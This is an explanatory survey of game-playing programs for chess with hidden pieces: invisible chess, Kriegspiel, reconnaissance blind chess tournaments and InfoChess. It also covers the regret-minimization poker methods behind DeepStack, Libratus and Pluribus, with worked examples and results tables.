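Bud and colleagues work through a position in which each side has one invisible bishop and White is to move. White thinks Black's bishop is equally likely to be on b4, a3, c5 or d6. It can't be on e7, because the black queen crossed that square on its way to h4. Black thinks White's bishop, which is really on e2, is equally likely to be on e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. Both advisors have a weight of 5.

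| White's move | Bishop on b4 | On a3 | On c5 | On d6 | Average (EU) | Added by hide or seek | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f3 | 34 | 394 | 376 | 64 | 217.00 | 0 | 217.00 |
| Bishop to d3 | 32 | 395 | 377 | 63 | 216.75 | 5 × 0.77 | 220.60 |
| Queen to d3 | 31 | 395 | 377 | 62 | 216.25 | 5 × (−0.22) | 215.15 |
| Pawn takes on c5 | 4 | −32 | 378 | −24 | 81.50 | 5 × 0.56 | 84.30 |

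GNU Chess by itself rates the knight move a quarter of a point higher than the bishop move. Neither side learns anything from the knight move, so the other advisors add nothing to its score. Moving the bishop makes Black much less certain where the bishop is, because it could have gone to any square within reach of the five it might have started from. Black's uncertainty rises by 0.77, equivalent to going from five equally likely squares to about eleven. This adds 3.85 points to the bishop move's score, so White plays the bishop to d3.

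By contrast, moving the queen to d3 shows Black that White's bishop isn't there, which leaves four possible squares instead of five. The pawn capture tests whether Black's bishop is on c5. It finds the bishop one time in four. Otherwise it rules out c5 but wastes the turn.

These hide and seek scores are plain changes in entropy, calculated with natural logarithms instead of the base-2 logarithms in the formula. The paper's text instead describes the exponential of the change, so it is unclear exactly what the weights multiplied in the experiments. Either version selects the bishop move here, and with plain changes any hide weight above about 0.33 would be enough to select it.

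The table also shows a flaw in the averaging. Nearly every sensible move scores close to 400 when Black's bishop is on a3 or c5, the two squares where a white pawn could capture it. GNU Chess apparently scores these moves as if White will win the bishop, because the bishop's position is visible on each board it evaluates. White can't see the bishop, and a pawn capture based on a guess averages less than 90. This looks like strategy fusion, the error in the earlier switch example.

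The same error makes information look almost worthless. If White could see the bishop, the best listed moves on the four boards would score 34, 399, 378 and 64, an average of 218.75, which is only 1.75 points better than moving the knight without seeing it. The program's scoring therefore gives little credit for finding hidden pieces, so the researchers had to add a separate reward for it.

The beliefs are crude too. Giving a3 and c5 a probability of 25 per cent each assumes that Black is as likely to put a bishop where a pawn can take it as on a safer square. If White gave those squares 5 per cent each and the two safer squares 45 per cent each, the knight move's average would fall from 217 to about 83. But if White were sure that Black would never use the exposed squares, they would become good hiding places. Bud and colleagues suggested that better predictions might make it possible to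 bluff in this way, by moving a hidden piece to an unlikely square.

### What invisibility was worth

The first experiments used only the strategic advisor on both sides and varied which pieces were invisible. Each pairing ran until it had 500 games with a winner, half with each colour. "One bishop against one rook" means that one player's bishop and the other's rook were invisible, though both sides still had all their pieces.

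The table gives the percentage of games won by the side with the invisible pieces in the left-hand column.

| Invisible pieces | Against none | Against one bishop | Against one rook | Against one queen | Against two bishops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| One knight | 89.0 | 39.0 | 53.4 | 39.2 | 13.2 |
| One bishop | 89.8 | – | 65.0 | 35.0 | 17.2 |
| One rook | 93.0 | 35.0 | – | 38.2 | 25.4 |
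| One queen | 93.0 | 65.0 | 61.8 | – | 43.8 |
| Two knights | 96.2 | 58.5 | 65.6 | 58.6 | 28.0 |
| Two bishops | 95.6 | 82.8 | 74.6 | 56.2 | – |
| Two rooks | 98.2 | 56.4 | 72.6 | 52.4 | 42.4 |

GNU Chess played both sides. The side with no invisible pieces won 10.2 per cent of games when its opponent had one invisible bishop and only 1.8 per cent when its opponent had two invisible rooks. Even a perfect player would probably lose more often than win if only the opponent could hide a piece. Nobody knows what a perfect player would score from that side, so it is unclear how much of the poor record was due to the handicap and how much to the program handling it badly.

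Dropping the draws makes little difference. They made up less than 10 per cent of all games and came mostly from endlessly repeated moves. If a tenth of the games against one invisible bishop had been draws, counting each as half a win would raise the weaker side's score from 10.2 per cent to about 14 per cent.

The side with an invisible bishop beat the side with an invisible rook in 65 per cent of games, even though a rook is worth more in ordinary chess. Two invisible bishops beat every other combination tested. Bud and colleagues explain that bishops come into play early, so they cause uncertainty sooner, while rooks usually wait behind other pieces.

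But that ranking depends on the opponent. Against a side with no hidden pieces, two rooks did slightly better than two bishops, 98.2 per cent to 95.6. Perhaps an early start matters less against such an opponent. The gap is only a little larger than chance would explain over 500 games, and the program's habits may account for some of it. A player that brought its rooks out sooner might value them differently.

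The researchers also added up each side's entropy over whole games. In one run of 250 games, White had two invisible bishops and Black had one. White won 190, and in all but one of those Black had faced more uncertainty in total. That was likely anyway, since Black had two hidden pieces to track and White had only one. The 60 games Black won are more informative, because the totals were much closer and White's was often higher.

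This fits the idea that the better-informed side tends to win, but low entropy may also be a result of winning, because capturing a hidden piece both gains material and removes uncertainty.

### Hiding helps a little, and seeking depends on the target

The next experiments are fairer because both sides had the same invisible piece. One player used only GNU Chess's averaged scores, and the other added either the hide or the seek advisor. If the advisor made no difference, each side should win about half of the 500 games, give or take four or five percentage points.

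| Weight of the advisor | Hide, one queen each | Hide, one bishop each | Seek, one queen each | Seek, one bishop each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.2% | 77.2% | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| 5 | 43.6% | 54.6% | 45.0% | 71.6% |
| 50 | 13.6% | 30.3% | 47.6% | 67.0% |

The paper gives two figures for the best hiding result, 77.2 per cent in its table (the figure used above) and 72.2 per cent in its text. Both are far too high to be due to luck.

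Hiding worked best as a tie-breaker. At a weight of 0.5, it mattered mainly when two moves were almost equally good as chess, like the knight and bishop moves in the example. At a weight of 50, a bishop move like the one to d3 would gain at least 38 points, enough to beat a much stronger move. The opponent may have been more confused, but the player was making too many bad moves to benefit. The advisor favoured moving the hidden piece but left GNU Chess to find a good square, because in the program's model most destinations raised the opponent's uncertainty equally.

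When the invisible pieces were bishops, the seek advisor had no measurable effect at a weight of 0.5, but at a weight of 5 the player using it won 71.6 per cent of games. That player often found and captured the enemy bishop early, which left only one side with an invisible piece. Against an invisible queen the advisor never helped, and at a weight of 5 it probably hurt. A queen moves often and can be anywhere on the board, so the player used turns on searches that found nothing.

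These matches are better evidence than the one-sided ones that methods for visible games need adapting when pieces are hidden. Neither player started with an advantage, and a simple reward for hiding or finding information was enough to beat the averaging method. The evidence is still limited, because the unaided player already had probabilities from the controller, so it was not an unmodified chess program, and GNU Chess was the only chess engine tested. The results also do not show how good the improved player was, since no humans played and Bud and colleagues knew of no program for comparison that could play even a full game of Kriegspiel.

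The trouble with queens also points to a weakness in using entropy to choose moves, which is that entropy ignores how much each possible state matters. D. J. White showed this with a reconnaissance example in a 1975 paper on the irrelevance of entropy to decision. Mela's *Information Theory and Search Theory as Special Cases of Decision Theory* (1961) had already argued that the link between information theory and the theory of searching was "tenuous", and that search problems belonged under the more general theory of statistical decisions.

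Suppose a hidden bishop could be on any of four harmless squares and a hidden queen on either of two, one of which would let it threaten checkmate. Finding the bishop removes 2 bits of uncertainty and finding the queen removes only 1, but the player should look for the queen. A better measure would be how much the information improves the player's result. The program could not get this from GNU Chess's scores, which already assumed that White would see the bishop.

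### Uncertain opponents and deceived ones

The hide advisor made opponents less certain of where pieces were without misleading them. In these experiments, the controller spread its probabilities over every square a piece could have reached, so it never ruled out the true square. Invisible chess therefore tested concealment but barely tested deception.

Entropy alone doesn't distinguish the two. A player might be 90 per cent sure that a bishop is on one square and give the other 10 per cent to a second square, where the bishop actually is. The player's entropy is only 0.47 bits, which suggests good information. But the surprise on learning the truth, measured as −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability given to the true square, is 3.3 bits.

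Murphy (2026) measures both in *InfoChess*, a newer chess-like game without captures, in which pieces are used to see or to block the opponent's view. On each turn, a player moves one ordinary piece and the king, then divides a total probability of 100 per cent among the squares where the enemy king might be. The player scores the percentage placed on the correct square. The game lasts 25 turns a side.

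Murphy wrote several simple agents and trained another by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from its scores. In most matches, entropy and average surprise stayed close, meaning the agents were about as uncertain as they should have been. The two measures diverged in matches against the trained agent, which suggests that it was moving its king in ways the belief model did not predict.

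Hiding the king could also hurt an agent. Among the simple agents, moving the king to the square where the opponent was least likely to see it lowered the opponent's score. But the simple agent that did best against the trained agent searched well and moved its king at random. Murphy suggests that the trained agent had learned to exploit the more predictable king movements of agents that tried to hide their kings.

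The Monash program had the same potential weakness. It chose the move with the highest total and used chance only to break ties, so an opponent who knew its weights could often have worked out when its hidden piece would move. The 1999 paper listed game theory among its design tools, but the 2001 program did not search for an equilibrium. The researchers never trained an opponent to exploit this weakness.

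## Kriegspiel and reconnaissance blind chess, 2005 to 2022

In 2001 the Monash researchers knew of no program that could play a full game of Kriegspiel, the oldest chess variant with hidden pieces, but one existed by 2005. Unlike the invisible chess player, it had no controller to supply its probabilities, and all of its opponent's pieces were hidden.

### The referee's game

Kriegspiel dates from 1899. Zhang and Sandholm trace it to Kriegsspiel, a war game that the Prussian army used for training in the early 19th century. In the army's game, according to Favini's *The dark side of the board* (2010), two generals gave orders to an umpire, who alone knew the full state and told each general only what his own units could see.

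The chess version keeps the umpire as a referee, and Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian (2005) set out its rules in *Game-Tree Search with Combinatorially Large Belief States*. The referee removes a captured piece from its owner's board without telling the owner which piece took it or telling the capturing player what they took. The referee announces every check to both players and says whether it comes along a rank, a file, a long diagonal or a short diagonal, or from a knight. If a player tries an illegal move, the referee says so but not why, and the player tries another.

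Players can therefore learn from a failed attempt without losing the turn. A pawn on e4 can move diagonally to d5 only to capture, so a player can try the move just to find out whether d5 is occupied. In invisible chess, a player who ran into a hidden piece lost the turn.

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley (1987), in *The Invisible Chessboard*, wrote that a Kriegspiel position is "both less and more than what a kibitzer sees". The player can't see the opponent's pieces, but remembers past moves, announcements and inferences.

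That memory is hard to give to a program. Parker and colleagues estimate that after twenty moves, more than 10<sup>13</sup> boards are consistent with the announcements a player has heard. In bridge, about 10 million layouts of the hidden cards are possible once the dummy's cards are on the table, and the number falls as play continues. Bridge hands also come from a random deal, so a program can easily generate plausible ones. To check whether a Kriegspiel board is possible, a program has to find a sequence of moves that leads to it and agrees with every announcement.

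Their program used determinization, with GNU Chess scoring the moves. It could evaluate about 350 guessed boards in 30 seconds. Against an opponent that moved at random, it won 39 per cent of games when the boards fitted only the latest announcement and 63 per cent when they fitted every announcement. Nearly all the other games were draws.

A hybrid program started with fully consistent boards and added less reliable ones when it ran short. It won 65 per cent of its games against the random mover, which was no real improvement, but it did significantly better than the stricter version when the two played each other. Later in the game, a board that fits the latest announcement is more likely to fit the earlier ones as well. The best of these programs still failed to beat a random mover about a third of the time, a weak result even for a game with many draws.

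### Paranoia, overconfidence and bluffing

The same three researchers then stopped treating Kriegspiel as a collection of visible games. *Overconfidence or Paranoia?* (Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian, 2006) describes a program that searches a tree of information sets and picks one move for each set. The search needs a model of the opponent, and the researchers tried two. The "paranoid" model assumes that the opponent has always made, and will always make, the move that is worst for the program. The "overconfident" model assumes that the opponent moves at random.

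Suppose a capture wins on 999 of 1,000 possible boards and loses on the other, while a quiet move draws on all of them. The paranoid program scores the capture as a loss because it assumes the worst board, so it plays the quiet move. A program that averages over the boards, treating them as equally likely, scores the capture almost as high as a certain win.

With 30 seconds a move and a search one move deep, the overconfident program beat a random mover in 48 per cent of games and lost 1 per cent. The paranoid program won only 5 per cent. A random mover fits the overconfident model perfectly, so matches between the two programs are a fairer test. When both searched two moves deep, the overconfident program won 19 per cent and lost 5 per cent. At three moves deep the gap almost disappeared, with 16 per cent won and 14 per cent lost.

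Searching deeper often hurt here, though it usually helps a chess program. Against the 2005 hybrid, the overconfident program won 19 per cent of its games and lost 5 per cent at depth one, but won 10 per cent and lost 18 per cent at depth three. A deeper search repeats a wrong assumption about the opponent more times. It also leaves less time to sample boards, and in games against the random mover the average sample fell from 1,683 boards to 67.

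Neither model allows for bluffing, because an opponent who sees everything can't be misled and one who moves at random has no beliefs to mislead. To plan a bluff, a program has to model what its opponent knows. Parker and colleagues add that the opponent the paranoid program assumes may be impossible, because it picks the best reply to each board separately, whereas a real opponent has to make the same reply on all the boards that look alike to them.

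Assuming the worst does make sense when the goal is a forced win. Russell and Wolfe (2005), in *Efficient Belief-State AND-OR Search, with Application to Kriegspiel*, looked for guaranteed checkmates. In an AND-OR search, the player needs only one working move at each of their own turns, but the plan must succeed on every possible board and against every reply. They made the search at least a hundred times faster on hard problems by building the plan one possible board at a time instead of handling all the boards together.

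Favini, working with Paolo Ciancarini in Bologna, calculated perfect play for four endings against a lone king: with a rook, a queen, two bishops, or a bishop and knight. The method works backwards from checkmate. Where it finds a forced win, the win holds even if the opponent sees the whole board and can move the king between any squares where the player thinks it might be.

For the rest of the game, Ciancarini and Favini wrote two versions of a program called Darkboard. The first merges a huge number of possible boards into one "metaposition", scores it with a function written for Kriegspiel, and runs a search that resembles minimax, as if the whole state were visible. The second uses Monte Carlo tree search, simulates the referee's future announcements, and makes some attempt to model the opponent. It needs much less hand-written chess knowledge and consistently beat the first. Favini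 rated the first slightly above the average human player and described the second as the strongest Kriegspiel program in the world in 2010.

### A private look each turn

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (JHU/APL) introduced reconnaissance blind chess in 2016 as a platform for research on military sensing, including how to allocate sensors and combine what they find. The pieces start and move as in chess, but each turn has four steps:

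1. The player learns whether the opponent has just captured a piece, and on which square.
2. The player picks a three-by-three area and sees what is on it. The opponent does not find out which area.
3. The player moves or passes.
4. The player learns where the moved piece stopped and whether it captured anything.

A rook, bishop or queen that runs into a hidden enemy piece captures it and stops there. Nobody announces check, kings may move into it, and the game ends when a player captures a king. Markowitz and colleagues point out that passing can be useful because it gives the opponent no new move to confirm by looking.

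Reconnaissance blind chess is easier for a program than Kriegspiel in that there are far fewer possible boards to consider. Clark (2021), in *Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess*, replayed about 98,000 games and recorded the largest number of boards that a player had to consider in each. The median was 4,869. A computer can list that many boards in full, but it cannot feasibly list the 10<sup>13</sup> of Kriegspiel.

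Tracking what the opponent knows is much harder. A view centered on an edge square falls partly off the board, which leaves 36 sensible areas to look at. Players can't see where their opponents look, and after ten turns an opponent could have chosen any of 36<sup>10</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup>, sequences of areas.

### Four competitions

JHU/APL and its partners ran tournaments alongside NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2019, 2021 and 2022. JHU/APL also held an online competition in 2020. The win–loss records in the table come from JHU/APL's *RBC Tournament History*, *NeurIPS 2021 Tournament* and *NeurIPS 2022 Tournament*.

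| Year | Programs | Winner | Record | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 22 | StrangeFish | 464–40 | Lists possible boards and scores moves on each with a chess engine |
| 2020 | 34 | Penumbra | Highest rating | Particle filter, neural network and playouts |
| 2021 | 18 | Fianchetto | 931–89 | StrangeFish's code, plus a neural chess engine to estimate which boards are likely |
| 2022 | 18 | StrangeFish2 | 905–105, 10 draws | Lists possible boards, weighs their likelihood and scores moves with a chess engine |

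Three of the four winners thus relied on engines built for ordinary chess. Taufeeque, Tongia and Kalyanakrishnan built Fianchetto on the public code of the 2019 winner.

The organisers entered a simple program called trout, which records what it last observed on each square, treats that record as the real board, and plays the move suggested by Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human at chess. Using a strong engine was not enough to win, and trout finished 11th in 2022. *The Machine Reconnaissance Blind Chess Tournament of NeurIPS 2022* (Gardner, Perrotta and colleagues, 2023) describes three better programs that also used Stockfish.

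| Program | How it used Stockfish | Rating in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| StrangeFish2 | Evaluates many possible boards and maximises the expected result | 1762 |
| Kevin | Predicts the opponent's looks and moves, then maximises the expected result | 1623 |
| Oracle | Plays the move that Stockfish recommends on the most boards | 1465 |
| trout | Follows Stockfish on a single guessed board | 1116 |

All four programs had access to superhuman chess skill, yet StrangeFish2 beat trout 59–1. The programs differed in other ways and may have given Stockfish different amounts of time, but this is still good evidence that a system's strength on a visible board predicts little about its strength on a hidden one, at least when the rest of the system varies this much. The result also qualifies the claim that methods for visible games fail on hidden ones unless someone adapts them. The unadapted methods did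 fail, but listing the possible boards and averaging over them was enough adaptation to win tournaments.

*Neural Network-based Information Set Weighting for Playing Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2024) gives an example that shows one weakness of Oracle's voting. White does not know whether a black knight has jumped to d3 or f3, and from either square it threatens to take White's king. White has a pawn that can capture on d3 and another that can capture on f3. Each capture wins on one possible board and loses on the other, so it averages about 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. Moving the king to safety scores 0.99 on both boards. A vote among the best moves on each board would never choose the king move, because it is second best on both, but a program that averages the scores of every legal move would.

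The 2022 results also bear on a problem from invisible chess, where rewarding any drop in entropy sometimes wasted turns. A program called SomeRegret narrowed the possible boards to a median of 13 after looking, the fewest of any program, but finished tenth. StrangeFish2, with a median of 32, looked where the answer was likely to improve its next move rather than where it could eliminate the most boards. The count is a crude measure because it ignores how likely each board is, and SomeRegret lost some rating points to crashes. Even so, Gardner and colleagues conclude that minimising uncertainty is not enough by itself.

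### How Penumbra works

Clark's Penumbra, which won in 2020 without a chess engine, tracks both where the pieces might be and what the opponent might know.

It starts by listing every board consistent with its own observations, then estimates the opponent's view with a particle filter, which represents a belief as a large collection of samples called particles. Suppose a program has 1,000 particles and predicts that a hidden bishop went to square A with a 60 per cent chance, B with 30 per cent and C with 10 per cent. About 600 particles then put the bishop on A, 300 on B and 100 on C. If the program looks at A and finds it empty, it deletes those 600 and replaces them with new ones made from the remaining 400. About 750 particles now have the bishop on B and 250 on C, which matches the correct new probabilities. The method fails if the opponent does something so unexpected that no particle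 includes it.

Penumbra keeps 4,096 particles, each a set of boards that the opponent might consider possible. It advances a particle by using a neural network to predict what an opponent with that view would do. If the result conflicts with Penumbra's observations, it rejects the result and tries again, up to 512 times. If every attempt fails, it uses a single random board that is still possible.

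A neural network needs input of a fixed size, but the number of boards in a set varies. Penumbra therefore takes at most 128 boards from the set and condenses them into a "synopsis" of 104 grids, each with a yes-or-no answer for every one of the 64 squares. If an enemy knight is on c6 on every sampled board, and a bishop is on b4 on some and e7 on others, one grid marks c6 as definitely a knight and another marks b4 and e7 as possibly a bishop. The synopsis does not record which pieces appear together on the same board, and Clark does not know how much this weakens Penumbra's play. The alternative, evaluating each board separately and combining the answers, can easily lead to strategy fusion.

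Penumbra chooses an action by running playouts, or simulated continuations of the game. Each playout picks a board to treat as real and a view for each side. The two sides then take turns looking and moving, each acting on its own synopsis instead of the real board. The network estimates who is winning at the end of each playout, and Penumbra chooses the action with the best average estimate. It judges looks and moves alike by the results they lead to, so it doesn't need the separate reward for information that the Monash program did.

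In Clark's later tests, Penumbra's network scored 1376 by itself and 1727 with playouts like those used in the competition. A version that also built a search tree reached 1747, while trout scored 997.

Penumbra is designed to exploit its particular opponent, whose name the server reveals, rather than to find an equilibrium. Clark trained parts of the network to imitate 11 specific programs. Identifying the opponent didn't always help. Against StockyInference, a strong program, Penumbra did better when it failed to recognise its opponent and treated it as a stronger player.

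Competition results can also reflect bugs as much as methods. Penumbra entered the 2019 tournament with largely the same algorithm and won fewer games than a program that moved at random. An error had made it always choose the last legal action on its list during playouts.

### Attacks that work only unseen

In one of its 2020 games, Penumbra moved its queen to g8, next to an enemy rook that could have taken it. Black looked elsewhere, and as far as Black knew, the queen could have been on any of 25 squares. The queen captured the king on the next turn. In another game, Penumbra put its queen in similar danger on h2, and the opponent found and took it.

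The value of such a gamble depends on how often the opponent looks in the right place. Suppose the player would win half the time without attacking, wins at once if the queen goes unnoticed, and wins one game in ten after losing it. If the opponent finds the queen with probability s, the attack wins with probability (1 − s) + 0.1s, or 1 − 0.9s. This is better than a half when s is below about 56 per cent. A program that assumes an all-seeing opponent would never attack, because such an opponent always finds the queen.

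Clark tested a milder form of this assumption by giving Penumbra's simulated opponents better information in some playouts and giving more weight to bad outcomes. Small adjustments made no clear difference, but using the largest settings for both lowered Penumbra's rating from 1711 to 1666.

The organisers also entered a program called attacker, which plays one of four scripted assaults and stops moving if the assault fails. In 2022 attacker won 417 games and trout won 426, with 180 of each program's wins coming against three very weak programs. Against the other programs, attacker won 28 per cent of its games and trout won 29 per cent, so a few memorised moves did about as well as trout's superhuman chess analysis of a wrong board. ROOKie, which finished fifth and never lost to trout, lost 14 of its 60 games against attacker. StrangeFish2 and Penumbra, by then renamed Châteaux, lost no games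 to it.

Learning can lead to the same style. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Supervised and Reinforcement Learning from Observations in Reconnaissance Blind Chess*, trained a network on past games and then by self-play, without search. It learned to attack the king recklessly, sometimes giving up its queen very early, which worked well against weak and middling programs. It reached 27th of 84 on the public leaderboard. In theory it should have randomised its moves to be less predictable, but it did slightly better by always playing its first choice, apparently because its opponents were not exploiting its habits.

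Strong programs still often chose moves that were good in ordinary chess. StrangeFish2's moves were among Stockfish's top three for the real board 62 per cent of the time, and Kevin's were 74 per cent. Gardner, Lowman and colleagues (2020), in *The First International Competition in Machine Reconnaissance Blind Chess*, had already found that successful strategies sometimes went against conventional chess wisdom. Hidden attacks may be one reason, and another may be that careful players spend moves defending against threats that turn out not to exist.

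### Strong compared with whom?

Deep Blue and AlphaGo beat players whom everyone accepted as the best in the world, but reconnaissance blind chess has no such players. People can join its leaderboard, but they played only about 6,300 of the 85,600 games in Penumbra's training data. The tournament ratings compare programs only with each other, so StrangeFish2's 1762 isn't comparable to a human chess rating of 1762. Kriegspiel allows a better comparison with human play because people have played it for over a century, but an "above average" program has shown much less than one that has beaten a champion.

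The objection is right about absolute strength but matters less for progress, because some programs competed in more than one year. Oracle, the strongest program running before the 2019 tournament, came third that year and sixth in 2022, when the winner also outperformed all of the previous year's entrants. For a few Kriegspiel endings, Favini's tables are a better standard than any human, because they give the fastest win that a player can force.

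A match against a human champion would not settle how exploitable a program is either, as KataGo's losses to a weak but specialised opponent showed. Gardner and colleagues see a hint of this problem in a cycle among the programs just below the winner. Fianchetto beat Kevin 31–29, Kevin beat Châteaux 32–28 and Châteaux beat Fianchetto 42–18, though only the last result is clearly more than luck. StrangeFish2's result against Kevin is at least as suggestive. Kevin had learned to predict play by imitating StrangeFish2's past games, and it lost to StrangeFish2 by only 31–29, while the similarly rated Châteaux lost 45–14. As of 2022, Gardner and colleagues knew of no practical method for this game that would be safe against an opponent who understood the method.

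Fog of war chess has a human standard for judging programs, which Kriegspiel and reconnaissance blind chess lack. Zhang and Sandholm counted 19,150 active players on chess.com's fog of war leaderboard in April 2025, including experts strong enough to test a program.

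## From poker to superhuman fog of war chess, 2007 to 2026

In 2022, reconnaissance blind chess still lacked a practical method that is safe against an opponent who understands it. Poker researchers had long been working on this problem. They looked for strategies close to an equilibrium, because in a two-player game an opponent gains nothing by studying such a strategy. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, introduced counterfactual regret minimization, the method that made this practical in large games. Obscuro, the first program to beat the best human at fog of war chess, uses a descendant of that method.

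### Learning from regret

A player's regret for not playing a move is how much more it would have earned than the move they played, given the same choice by the opponent. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, give the example of a player who loses a dollar by playing rock against paper. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won a dollar, so the regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors.

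Regret matching, which the economists Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, turns regrets into a strategy. The player adds up the regret for each move over all rounds so far, ignores any negative totals, and applies this rule:

probability of a move = its total regret / sum of all positive total regrets

If no total is positive, the player chooses every move with equal probability. After losing with rock, the player would choose paper one-third of the time and scissors two-thirds of the time.

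In the flank game, an attacker gains 1 by striking an unguarded flank A, 0.5 by striking an unguarded flank B, and nothing by striking a guarded one. If both players use regret matching and choose by coin toss in round one, striking A averages 0.5, striking B averages 0.25, and the coin toss averages 0.375. The attacker's regret is therefore +0.125 for A and −0.125 for B. The defender has the same regrets for guarding A and B, so in round two the attacker always strikes A and the defender always guards it.

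| Round | Attacker strikes A | Defender guards A | Attacker's total regret afterwards (A, B) | Defender's total regret afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.125, −0.125 | 0.125, −0.125 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.125, 0.375 | 0.125, −1.125 |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | −0.25, 0.5 | 0.125, −1 |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | −0.75, 0.5 | 0.125, −0.5 |

The players keep adjusting to each other. By round seven the defender guards B four times in five, and in round ten the attacker goes back to striking A about two times in three. Neither player's current strategy settles quickly, but the average over all rounds approaches the equilibrium, in which the attacker strikes A one time in three. The attacker's average rate of striking A swings widely at first, from 19 per cent after nine rounds to 55 per cent after 17.

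Zinkevich and colleagues prove that average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. In the flank game, their bound guarantees that after 80,000 rounds neither player could gain more than 0.01 a round by abandoning the average strategy.

Regret matching would be a poor way to play a real opponent round by round. Neller and Lanctot point out that an opponent who understood the rule could make the same calculations and exploit each bias before the player corrected it. A program therefore learns through self-play before the match and then plays the average strategy.

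### From one move to a whole game

A poker player needs a strategy for every information set, or combination of cards held and bets seen. Counterfactual regret minimization keeps separate regret totals for each one. It calculates what each move would have earned if the player had tried to reach that point, then weights the result by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would allow it. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at all the information sets. A program can therefore improve each decision separately and still approach an equilibrium of the whole game.

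In Kuhn's three-card poker, a program can learn to bluff this way without anyone telling it to. Both players begin by choosing their actions at random. When the first player holds the 1, betting loses 0.5 on average, because the opponent folds half the time, and passing loses 1.25. The player's regret for not betting is therefore positive, so in the next round it always bluffs with the 1. But the second player has also learned to call every bet with the 2 or the 3. The bluff now loses 2, whereas passing and then folding would have lost only 1.

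After these two rounds, the total regret is 0.375 for betting and 0.625 for passing, so the player bluffs 37.5 per cent of the time in the third round. This is close to the one-in-three bluff in Kuhn's solution, though partly by luck, since the totals keep changing afterwards.

Full-size poker was too large to handle this way directly. The simplest two-player form of Texas hold'em, in which every bet has a fixed size, has almost 10<sup>18</sup> game states. Zinkevich and colleagues grouped similar hands together to reduce the game to 1.65 × 10<sup>12</sup> states, then ran two billion rounds of self-play in under 14 days on four processors. In the simplified game, the resulting strategy could lose at most 0.0022 of a bet per hand. But they warned that an opponent who distinguished between hands the simplified game grouped together might still exploit the strategy.

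### Three programs that beat poker professionals

No-limit hold'em, in which players choose the size of their bets, has more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, a number comparable to Go's. Programs that solved a simplified version in advance were still losing to professionals in 2015. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that a simple program designed to exploit weaknesses could win over 3 big blinds (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per hand from each of three leading programs of this kind. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand.

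Their program, DeepStack, works out a new strategy each time it has to act. It tracks the probability of each hand it might hold, given its own past play, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand they might hold. It then runs counterfactual regret minimization over the next few actions and uses a neural network to estimate what happens after that.

The network differs from a chess evaluation function because a poker situation has no single value. In Kuhn's game, calling a bet with the 2 breaks even on average if the opponent always bluffs with the 1, and loses 2 if the opponent never bluffs. DeepStack's network therefore takes as input the probability of each hand that either player might hold, and returns a value for each of those hands. Moravčík and colleagues trained it on millions of randomly generated poker situations.

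In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack and lost an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. Eleven of the 33 finished the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of those by a statistically significant margin.

In January 2017, the program Libratus faced a harder test, against four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. Brown and Sandholm describe its method in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. Libratus first used regret minimization in self-play to compute a "blueprint", a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game. During a hand, it solved the rest of the game in more detail. Solving that part in isolation would be unsafe because the right play can depend on parts of the game that never came up, a property called non-locality.

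To get around this, the solver gives an imaginary opponent a choice for every hand they might hold. The opponent can take the amount the blueprint would have let them win, or play on against the new strategy. If any hand would do better by playing on, the solver keeps adjusting the new strategy. A third component added detail to the blueprint where the professionals' bets had shown it was lacking.

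Libratus won its 120,000-hand match by an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, according to The Gradient's *Libratus*. That equals 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, the unit used for DeepStack, but the two programs faced different opponents, so their margins don't show which is stronger.

Pluribus, built by the same researchers, beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019, according to the technology blog youngju.dev (2026). The equilibrium guarantee applies only to two-player games in which one player's gains equal the other's losses, so Pluribus succeeded in practice with less theoretical support.

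In *Libratus*, a shorter paper on their program, Brown and Sandholm call the techniques used for chess and Go "ineffective" in poker. That is true of the unmodified techniques, but DeepStack kept the general design of a chess or Go program, a limited search with a learned evaluation at the end, and changed what the search computed and what the evaluation took into account.

### The common-knowledge obstacle

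These poker methods did not transfer to chess with hidden pieces. Before solving part of a game, they needed the common-knowledge set, which contains every position that the players cannot jointly rule out. A program builds this set by starting with the positions consistent with what it has observed. For each one, it adds the positions consistent with what the opponent might have observed, then does the same from its own side for each of those, and repeats until no new positions appear.

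*Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) uses a number game to show how little common knowledge players can have. A referee picks a whole number from 1 to 100, then tells one player which of the pairs 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and so on contains it, and tells the other which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on contains it. If the number is 4, the first player knows that it is 4 or 5. If it were 5, the second player would think it might be 6, and if it were 6, the first player would think it might be 7. The chain continues up to 100 and, in the other direction, down to 1. Each player knows the number to within one, but their only common knowledge about it is that it lies between 1 and 100.

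In two-player hold'em, the set of possible deals is manageable because all bets are public and each player hides only two cards. One player can hold any of 1,326 hands and the other any of the remaining 1,225, for a total of about 1.6 million deals. Poker also allows shortcuts that avoid most of the work for each deal. Zhang and Sandholm note that Pluribus would not have been feasible without these shortcuts.

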